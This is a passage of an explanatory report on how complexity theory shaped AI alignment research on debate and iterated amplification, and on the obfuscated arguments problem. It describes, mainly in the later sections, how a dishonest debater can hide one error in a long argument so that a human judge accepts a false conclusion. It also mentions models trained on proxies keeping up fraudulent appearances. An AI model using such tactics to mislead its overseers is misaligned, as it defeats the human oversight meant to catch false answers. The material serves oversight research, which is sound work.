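# How complexity-theoretic arguments have redirected alignment research agendas

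## What did complexity theory promise for debate and amplification?

Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the resources, chiefly time and memory, that a computer needs to solve them. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, including on tasks where nobody can check the result. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI applied complexity theory to alignment by modelling the human supervisor as a weak computer and the AI system as a strong one. They then asked which problems the supervisor could still get true answers to.

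Theorems and informal arguments about efficient computation have since affected the plans of several alignment groups. An argument about long proofs with flaws that nobody can find cast doubt on debate and amplification, two ways of training systems that know more than their supervisors. Cryptographers' work on undetectable backdoors (hidden behaviours that no efficient test can reveal without a secret key) raised doubts about how much interpretability research can guarantee when it explains a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, took up and later moved away from mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for a different internal reason than usual. This report starts with debate and amplification because complexity theory at first gave researchers reason to be optimistic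 about them.

### Complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Testing whether a number is prime by trial division takes about 10^50 steps for a hundred-digit number, and ten times as many for every two digits added, so it does not run in polynomial time, though faster primality tests do. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for the problems computers can solve in practice.

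NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Finding those values may mean trying all 2^n combinations, but checking a proposed choice takes only one pass through the formula.

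MA, short for Merlin-Arthur, adds randomness to the checking. Merlin can compute anything and offers a proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers and may err with a small probability. Suppose Merlin claims that a long algebraic formula has an equivalent half as long. He writes down the shorter formula, and Arthur evaluates both at random points from a large range. Two different polynomials agree at only a small fraction of such points, so Arthur will almost certainly detect a false claim, even when multiplying out both formulas would take exponential time.

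PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win at Go, on a board of any size and with a cap on the number of moves. A program can search the whole game tree one line of play at a time, reusing the same memory for each. NEXP resembles NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long. An example is deciding whether a logical formula with 2^n clauses is satisfiable, given a short program that prints any single clause on request. Just writing out a satisfying assignment could take exponential time.

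Each class here contains the one before it. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

These definitions concern the worst case. An algorithm solves a problem in polynomial time only if it does so on every input, and a proof that a problem is hard means that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, perhaps ones that never come up. The classes also don't describe people very well, because they describe how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of the input, while a human judge has a fixed amount of time and effort to spend. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a July 2020 post that ranked alignment methods by class, pointed out that a person can solve satisfiability puzzles with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is as hard as any in NP, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although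 that task is in P.

### How debate and amplification work

Developers usually train a model by demonstrating good behaviour or by scoring the model's behaviour, and both methods fail when the task is too hard for the people doing this. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers usually get around the problem by rewarding a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and his coauthors worried that a system trained hard to raise the proxy might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances.

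Iterated amplification builds the training signal for hard questions out of easier ones. A human expert given a hard question writes a subquestion, passes it to the current model, reads the reply, and writes another. After a fixed number of rounds, the expert composes an answer to the original question. The model then learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the answers produced by the expert working with several copies of the model. The improved model rejoins the team, which can now handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. At first the model answers at random, so the expert in effect works alone, but later the expert only has to coordinate the copies. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the expert's choices of subquestions and final answers, and generates most of the training data in the expert's place. *An overview of 11 proposals for building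 safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the plain version, in which the model only ever imitates the team.

If all goes well, the finished model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the true answers, and they needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program took the place of the human, so the experiment could not show whether people can break real problems into pieces, as the researchers acknowledged.

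Debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training by self-play reinforces whatever wins. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answers.

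The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters pursue a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration about beaches, prices and weather, and one who drops it to start another has conceded. The approach depends on the paper's stated central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

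Amplification and debate both work on a tree of questions and subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the same two debaters argue over the subquestions, and each has a stake in the answer to the top question. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained how debate saves the judge work in an interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. One debater has a whole tree of argument in mind, and the other follows a path down it, looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent does this and ends at a sound leaf, the judge has learned something about the whole tree from one path.

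### The PSPACE theorem

To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many moves, gives the right answer.

A small formula is enough to see why. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and consider the statement:

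∃x ∀y ∃z: (x = 1 or y = 1) and z = y

The statement is that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes both conditions hold. Alice defends the statement and Bob attacks it. Alice chooses the variables that follow "there is" and Bob chooses the one that follows "for every", in the order they appear. Alice plays x = 1, Bob plays y = 0, and Alice matches him with z = 0. The judge puts the three values into the formula, finds that both conditions hold, and awards Alice the win. If she had started with x = 0, Bob's y = 0 would have broken the first condition and he would have won.

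The statement is true exactly when Alice has a strategy that wins against every reply, so if both sides play perfectly, the result of one game settles whether it is true. The judge has looked at only one of the eight possible endings. With a hundred variables, the transcript would have a hundred moves, while the tree of possible games would have about 10^30 endings.

Changing the order of the variables makes the statement false:

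∃x ∃z ∀y: (x = 1 or y = 1) and z = y

Alice must now fix z before Bob picks y, so Bob can win by picking the opposite value. But if Alice plays x = 1 and z = 1 and Bob carelessly answers y = 1, both conditions hold, and the judge accepts a false statement without making an error. A single game is evidence about the game tree only to the extent that the loser had no better move.

The paper's proof takes two lines because it relies on the textbook fact that every problem in PSPACE translates in polynomial time into a formula of this kind. The translation itself works like a small debate. Alice claims that a computer which starts in state A will be in state C after 2^n steps, and she names the state B that it reaches halfway. If C is wrong, then either A does not lead to B or B does not lead to C. Bob challenges the faulty half, Alice names its midpoint, and after n rounds they disagree about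 one step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to the exact number of primes below 2^n. Alice states the total and the count for each half, Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and the dispute narrows to a single number that the judge tests for primality. The best algorithm they knew of for calculating the total directly takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, while the judge only does some addition and one primality test.

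Longer debates reach harder problems, and the paper pairs each length with a familiar way of training a model.

| Moves in the debate | What the judge can settle | Class | Training analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Claims with a certificate the judge can check | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Claims that survive the best single objection | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Two-round games |
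| A fixed number n | Claims that survive n alternating moves | nth level of the polynomial hierarchy | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | Any problem solvable in polynomial memory | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Complexity theorists had long used "debate systems", with two unbounded debaters and a bounded verifier, to study how hard games are. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the equivalence between PSPACE and debates of polynomial length to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Irving and colleagues added the suggestion that the verifier could be a person and the debaters neural networks. The equivalence means that a debate under these rules cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, because a program can work out the result by searching the tree of possible debates with about as much memory as one transcript fills.

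The verifier also needs to read very little of the debate. Drucker recounts a result by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor that a verifier using random numbers can decide any PSPACE problem after inspecting a constant number of bits of a suitably designed debate. More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proved that every problem debate can decide needs only a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the input's length. These theorems are encouraging for anyone who hopes to use scarce human attention as the training signal.

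Amplification seemed at first to reach the same class as debate, PSPACE. Irving and colleagues noted that PSPACE can be described equivalently as games of polynomial length or as recursion of polynomial depth, and that debate corresponds to the games and amplification to the recursion. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a later post from the same month as the ranking of methods, raised amplification to EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. (HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised tree of people who can put subquestions to copies of themselves.) In the proof, which its author first worked out for a different method, each question concerns a single cell of a computer's memory at a single moment. This keeps every question short enough for a person to read, even when the computation is exponentially long. Like the debate theorem, the result describes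 a model that has reached its optimum.

### Cross-examination and NEXP

The next extension began with experiments on human debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's work on debate in the second half of 2019, in which people debated tricky physics questions before judges who knew less physics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team introduced stricter rules that made debaters focus on one claim at a time, but ambiguity then emerged as a different problem.

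A dispute about primes illustrates the problem. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10, when the true total is four. If the opponent challenges the count of three, the dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the count of two, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each count survives on its own because the debater changes the meaning of "between" to suit the challenge. In the physics debates, a phrase like "the displacement of the iceberg" could be reinterpreted in many such ways, and a debater limited to 250 characters could not rule them all out.

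The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that point. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know how the debate continued, and quote its answers to the judge. A dishonest debater must therefore settle on one meaning of "between" before knowing which point the opponent will attack. If the copies give conflicting answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy of a neural network is trivial, but nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised awkward substitutes for its experiments.

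In theory, the rule extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose each clause in the earlier formula with 2^n clauses mentions three variables, and Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists. The assignment is too long for her to write down, but Bob can ask saved copies of Alice for the value of any variable. The copies have no information about which clause he plans to attack, so they can't tailor their answers to the dispute, and the answers together behave like one fixed assignment. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, this one must violate some clause. Bob names that clause and quotes the answers for its three variables, and the judge checks them. Barnes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a computer whose states are too long to fit in the transcript. The halving argument otherwise fails there because any short description of the midpoint is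 vague.

They reported that the rule also seemed to help in practice, but they had doubts about training with it. A debater under cross-examination gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. The team suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, which would leave "optimal play" without a clear meaning.

### The hope and the assumption behind it

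In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano recall the hope that alignment researchers had drawn from these results. They had hoped that a developer could reward the right answer as long as some argument for it existed in which a person could understand each step, even if the argument was exponentially long and nobody would ever read all of it. The debaters would unpack the small part under dispute, and the judge could trust the rest. A supervisor would then only need to judge the last small disagreement correctly, without having to follow the system's reasoning.

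Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and listed reasons human judges might fail, including prejudice and an inability to follow unfamiliar concepts. They also noted that the halving argument works only for deterministic processes. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable.

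The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and this was the assumption that later failed. The judge has little to do because the debaters do the rest of the work. To choose a value for y, for example, Bob must know which side wins from each of the two positions his choice could produce. He can see this at a glance with three variables, but with a hundred he may have to search most of a tree with 10^30 endings. Cross-examination requires even more computation, since he must find one violated clause among 2^n.

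Nobody at OpenAI took the assumption of unlimited computing power literally. Barnes and Christiano explain that they expected trained debaters to have compact internal representations that would let them handle problems that are exponentially large when spelled out for a person. On this view the theorem was an idealisation, and the practical question was how far real debaters would fall short of it.

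The comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* contain a sceptical argument that is hard to dismiss. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, but debate and its relatives would solve such problems at their optimum. So if P is smaller than PSPACE, no machine that anyone can build plays the optimal strategy, and a safety argument that considers only that strategy does not apply to any real system. A reply in the same thread was that results about an optimum still have some value, because an engineer reasonably trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably converges given infinite data and computing power, even though no one will ever have them. That is fair, but it does not address what happens near the optimum, where real systems would be. In the formula game, for example, one careless move by Bob was enough for the judge to accept a falsehood.

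Irving and colleagues also saw this gap, and conceded that their hope for nearly optimal play was "far from a solid argument". Their best support for it came from games such as Go, where an amateur who watches two professionals can fairly guess that the winner is the stronger player, although neither plays perfectly. They also ran a small experiment in which two players tried to convince a neural network judge which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent from six pixels chosen by an honest player and a liar who had to name a false digit in advance. However, both players chose their pixels by searching through 10,000 trial games per move, with full access to the judge. Good play was therefore easy to compute, so the experiment did not address the worry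 about questions where it is hard to compute.

The team's account of its 2019 work lists arguments too long for either debater to understand among the open problems. A year later, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that an honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. They had also concluded that if the debaters can only solve problems in P, the judge can trust conclusions only up to MA, a drop from NEXP almost back to NP.

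Whether a fall of this kind justifies a change of research direction depends on four questions. The first is whether the argument implies what researchers inferred from it. The hope about unreadably large arguments was an inference from a theorem about perfect players, and a limit on debaters in P is likewise a statement about the worst case. The second is whether the argument's assumptions fit trained systems, which have finite computing power and are given particular questions instead of the hardest ones. The third is whether the argument caused the change or supplied a public reason for a move already under way. The fourth is whether later theory or experiments have supported the argument.

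## What is the obfuscated arguments problem?

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020, after more than a year of work on OpenAI's debate experiments. They had changed the rules of debate several times to stop dishonest debaters from winning, but had no fix for this tactic.

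### The experiments

People who had studied the physics questions played the debaters. Barnes and colleagues took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. They wanted questions that the debaters could answer with confidence, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single insight would settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed clearly what happens, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

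The team struggled to find good judges. It first planned to show finished transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but worried that these workers rushed. It then tried stronger judges who could question the debaters, but the free-form debates remained unreliable even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and Christiano later recruited judges through another online service, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted judges who could reason carefully but would still find the debate questions hard.

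In the structured debates that replaced the free-form ones, both debaters began each round with a few short claims in support of their answers and then objected to each other's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and this continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to decide. Whoever won the last round won the whole debate. Besides these rounds and cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano describe several smaller repairs:

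| Problem | What went wrong | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading implications | A debater made only true claims that together suggested a false answer | The debaters can also argue about which answer the round's claims support |
| Unclear truth | Some claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false, such as "the King of France is bald" | The judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one |
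| Looping | A debater kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays a little of their score to choose the next topic |
| Overconfidence | A debater gained by calling a likely claim nearly certain | The debaters' scores depend on how accurate their stated probabilities are |

Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98 per cent and the dishonest debater gives 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a score based on the logarithm of the stated probabilities. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points over the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points on the true ones and loses more than 10 on the false ones.

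In her interview with Filan, Barnes explained another use for charging debaters to choose the topic. A lay judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake does not know which accusation to pursue, but the physicists do. An honest debater can pay to steer the debate towards a real flaw and win the payments back on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who pays to search a sound argument finds no flaw and loses the payments. This works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

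### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes had already met this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, and higher pressure sends water farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this reasoning was wrong but could not say where. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this, because they wanted one very small claim to decide each debate, without asking a lay judge to weigh two large arguments.

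Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that makes the difficulty exact. Let F be a false claim. Let A be a statement that neither debater can settle and that both consider as likely to be true as false, for instance that some digit of pi, far beyond any that computers have reached, is even. The dishonest debater supports F with two claims:

(1) A
(2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if A, then F", which in logic is false only when A is true and F is false. Together the two claims imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the false claim is (2), and if A is false, it is (1). Both debaters can follow this reasoning, but neither knows whether A is true.

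If the honest debater asks for support, the dishonest debater brings in two more statements of the same kind, B and C, and splits each claim again:

(1.1) B ⇒ A
(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of the four is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C:

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | (1.1) |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) |
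| True | Either | True | (2.1) |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) |

In the top row, B is true and A is false, so "if B, then A" is false. Claim (1.2) has that false statement as its premise, and an implication with a false premise counts as true. The other two claims are true because they end in "if A, then F", which is true whenever A is false.

Each of the four claims has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. Another round of splitting gives eight claims, again with exactly one false, and after d rounds there are 2^d. With d = 20, the tree has 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, and a judge who checks 1,000 of them at random finds the false one about 0.1 per cent of the time. A debate follows only one path down the tree, so an honest debater who has to guess at each of the twenty branches reaches the false claim about once in a million debates. In the rest, the last claim is true and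 the dishonest debater wins.

A debater with unlimited computing power would work out A, B, C and the rest and go straight to the false claim, so the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues is unaffected. The logic example proves that a debater can spread one error thinly over a long argument, but not that the result would fool anyone. A judge would surely find it odd if a debater defending an answer about icebergs brought up the digits of pi.

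### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that their other simple example has the same weakness. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. Fast tests show that the number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without revealing them.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has factors, reports the result of such a test, and proves the test correct in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater says that there are no factors, because there is none below some number X and none above it. Both debaters need to consider only the smaller factor, and the dishonest one picks X so that this factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the dishonest debater's two claims is false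 but cannot tell which. Anyone who could reliably pick the right side could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest argument, claiming that the proof of the primality test contains an error somewhere. As the debaters break either argument into smaller steps, they reach a claim that one of them calls true and the other calls almost certainly true. Such claims are always true in the honest argument, and they are true in the dishonest one except in the very rare case where the debate lands on a factor.

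Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence that the proof is sound, without treating the failure to find factors as evidence that there are none. A commenter on their post asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest argument. In this case the judge probably could, and Barnes told Filan that the proof is not very long.

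### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument concerns cases without such a telltale difference. It has four premises:

1. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with a long argument in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
2. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are, and the argument is too long for anyone to have much chance of finding them by checking steps at random.
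3. Some true conclusions also need arguments so long, and so dependent on every step, that a few hidden errors would overturn them. A dishonest debater can claim that such errors exist without pointing to one.
4. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if it had one.

If all four hold, the judge sees much the same thing whichever side is honest. One debater says the risk of a flaw in a complicated argument is small enough to trust it, and the other says the risk is too large. The steps the judge checks turn out to be correct.

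The judge must then give up either soundness, because trusting such arguments will reward some false answers, or completeness, because rejecting them will stop some honest debaters from winning with true answers. Commenting on the newer protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since a judge can keep soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This would be a good solution if honest debaters seldom needed long and fragile arguments.

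Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions. One was less than half complete and already contained about 30 claims. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims with only one branch followed to the end. The honest debater would probably have lost on one of those claims and had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air. Long arguments are fragile because small doubts add up. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37 per cent.

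The debaters' final disagreements were also very small. In one honest argument, the largest gap between their stated probabilities at the end of a branch was about 100 per cent versus 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

An obfuscated argument does not reflect its author's reasons for believing anything, but this does not reliably give it away, because an honest debater's argument may also differ from the reasoning that led to their answer. A physicist may reach an answer quickly through intuition and shortcuts, and then have to justify each shortcut or construct a longer argument that avoids them all.

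The premise that the honest debater cannot reassure the judge is perhaps the easiest to doubt, because it seems to fail in the RSA-2048 example. Barnes and Christiano name three ways it could hold. The honest argument might be so obscure that nobody would find a flaw in it. The honest debater might not know whether the opponent could find one. Or the honest debater might know but be unable to explain why, having learned it by working through many similar problems.

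### Why the judge can only trust conclusions in MA

The problem undercut OpenAI's hope that a judge could trust arguments of any length. Barnes and Christiano came to think that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough power to verify. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, these are the conclusions in the complexity class MA, where a prover, Merlin, writes out a proof for a verifier, Arthur, to check.

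A polynomial-time debater can write or read an argument of polynomial length and find any flaw in it that is visible in a single step, so the debaters can present the whole argument, as Merlin does with his proof. If the argument is exponentially long, they can examine only a tiny part of it. Debate was supposed to overcome this limit by letting the honest debater go directly to the flaw, but an obfuscated argument prevents this. Barnes and Christiano offered the limit as an analogy and did not prove a theorem about it.

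Robust arguments, which remain correct unless they contain many flaws, are an exception to the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the steps beneath it are false. If it does fail, twenty random checks would miss every false step at most about 0.3 per cent of the time, even if the argument had a trillion steps. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2025) builds on a related assumption, stability, which requires that small errors in the probabilities assigned to an argument's steps do not change its conclusion.

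*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a more formal account of the efficiency that debate loses to obfuscated arguments. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person can follow each step only when it is expanded into another 1,000, so a complete version for human readers has a million steps. In a debate with two levels, one debater writes the 1,000 steps, the other picks a suspicious one, and the first expands only that one, so they write about 2,000 steps in total. But the first debater may include steps whose answers neither debater knows, and get exactly one of them wrong. The opponent then has no basis for picking a step, so to be sure of catching the error the debaters must expand all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

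Debate is hardly needed when there is enough computation to write out and check every step of the arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer could have both sides write out their entire proofs, then run a model trained to imitate a human checker over every step. This could still reach conclusions whose arguments are far too long for an unaided person to check. The arguments would only have to be small compared with the computation used in training, so for a large model they could be very long.

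Barnes and Christiano reported that the MA limit had caused serious trouble in the experiments, though they expected readers to find it academic. In many situations, an expert can be justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence with every step clear to a layperson. The expert's argument is short because it uses sophisticated concepts, which the expert may trust because they have worked before. Barnes gave Filan the example of a physicist who has learned that conservation of energy usually works better than adding up forces for a certain kind of problem. A debater could defend this by claiming that the method worked on the first half of all past problems and on the second half, and inviting the opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater remembers every past problem, so if one of the claims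 were false, neither could tell which.

### The counterpart in amplification

Like debate, amplification depends on breaking questions into parts, though it has no opponent who searches for flaws. A reader of the December 2020 post asked how the problem applied to amplification, and Barnes replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. Unless they unpack the entire tree of subquestions, developers cannot always distinguish a wrong answer built on such a decomposition from a right answer built on a good one.

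Suppose a person wants to know whether a huge number is prime. They divide the possible factors into millions of ranges and ask a separate copy of a model whether each range contains a factor. The copies cannot search their ranges, but "no factor here" is the right answer for almost all of them, so a model trained to predict answers learns to give it every time. The person combines the answers and concludes that the number is prime, even if it is composite. Nearly every answer is correct, so someone who checks a few will probably find nothing wrong.

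In debate, a dishonest debater has a reason to look for a decomposition like this one. In amplification as Christiano and colleagues described it, the expert tries to choose good subquestions and the model imitates the expert, so a bad decomposition would have to arise by mistake or as a side effect of training. The case against amplification is therefore somewhat weaker, unless the model choosing the subquestions has other aims. Barnes said she planned to write a post on the subject. A later reader could not find one and asked whether the problem explained why interest in amplification had declined, but the exchange does not include an answer.

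### First objections and replies

One commenter suggested having each debater write out a detailed argument in plain language before the debate. The other debater could then quote short passages from it and object that they were contradictory or unsupported. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined people running debate in practice. But it helps only when the argument is short enough to write out in full, which again limits debaters in P to MA.

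Another commenter proposed that the honest debater should respond to an obfuscated argument by starting a debate about whether it is one. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's suspicion often comes from experience and is hard to defend in a debate. A physicist might feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to say more. Barnes told Filan that she could sometimes recognise a fishy argument in mechanics, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, which is the position a lay judge is in on every question.

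This reply is convincing for suspicions that come only from experience, but in the RSA-2048 example the honest debater has a reason that a judge can understand, which is that checking a proof is easier than factoring the number. Barnes returned to the difference between the two arguments in 2025. She wrote that debaters can use mathematical concepts to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they cannot tell which range contains a factor. She said one of the remaining hopes was a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know which part of an argument to attack.

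### What was new in 2020

Barnes and Christiano noted that Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that perfect play can be too hard to compute. The account of the 2019 experiments also includes a formal case much like the factoring example. The honest debater has an indirect proof that some string of bits satisfies a condition but cannot find the string, and the dishonest debater denies that it exists in either half of the possibilities.

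The new claim was that people debating in ordinary language could often produce such situations in ways that were hard to tell from honest debate. This matters because worst-case hardness might affect only a few strange questions. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without looking at every claim. They also found the tactic in free-form debates, though its benefit was less clear there because dishonest debaters had simpler tricks.

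The evidence for this claim is thin. Barnes and Christiano gave worked examples but no measured success rate. One commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had assigned the probabilities of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, and asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. Barnes answered that they had not done so systematically and that she would welcome such experiments. In April 2021 she told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. They had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice. She did not think this should necessarily convince others, though she remained pessimistic.

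By 2025 she had further doubts, and wrote in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol that her general method for constructing such arguments might well fail for arbitrary claims, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence that would not all fail together. Irving replied that later experiments on supervising capable systems, including debate experiments, had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

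## Did it lead groups to scale back debate and amplification?

Barnes and Christiano changed their plans before anyone had measured how often obfuscated arguments succeed. They wrote in December 2020 that the problem might limit both debate and amplification. They also thought theory or machine-learning experiments would probably suit the next questions better than more debates between people. Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, gave a similar account to Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. He said Barnes had been quickly finding and fixing flaws in the debate rules, one cycle after another, until the team reached obfuscated arguments and got stuck.

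The two accounts make a good case that the argument halted progress in OpenAI's debates between people. The link is harder to establish for amplification, and for the research that Christiano took up next. The main changes came in this order:

| Date | Group | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | OpenAI | Barnes and Christiano report the problem and turn towards learning the prior |
| 2021 | ARC | Christiano leaves OpenAI, founds ARC and publishes a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) |
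| 2023 | Anthropic and New York University | Researchers test debate with looser rules |
| 2023–2024 | Google DeepMind | Researchers publish theory and experiments on debate |
| May 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Its alignment agenda uses debate as the worked example |
| July 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | It launches a fund that covers complexity theory |
| June 2026 | Resolution | Irving and others launch a nonprofit that includes debate and amplification in its plans |

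### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. For example, a dermatologist who has seen thousands of rashes may recognise one at a glance, without reasoning that a patient could follow. Debate deals with step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that much of what a model knows is supported by a step-by-step argument, however long.

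If debaters cannot find the flaws in long arguments, debate can verify less of what a model has learned from data. Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for grounds to trust what the model has learned without debating each answer. Barnes and Christiano had been thinking about the second option, and in particular about learning the prior, a proposal that Christiano published in July 2020 and that Barnes also called imitative generalisation.

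Suppose a developer has seventy years of weather and harvest records and wants harvest forecasts for a much hotter climate. A network trained on the records may learn a rule that fails outside the temperatures in its data. In learning the prior, the developer instead searches for a text, z, that describes how crops respond to heat and water. People judge how plausible z is on its own, and how likely each past harvest would have seemed to someone who believed z. If x is a year's weather and y is its harvest, the search looks for the z with the highest value of

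log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

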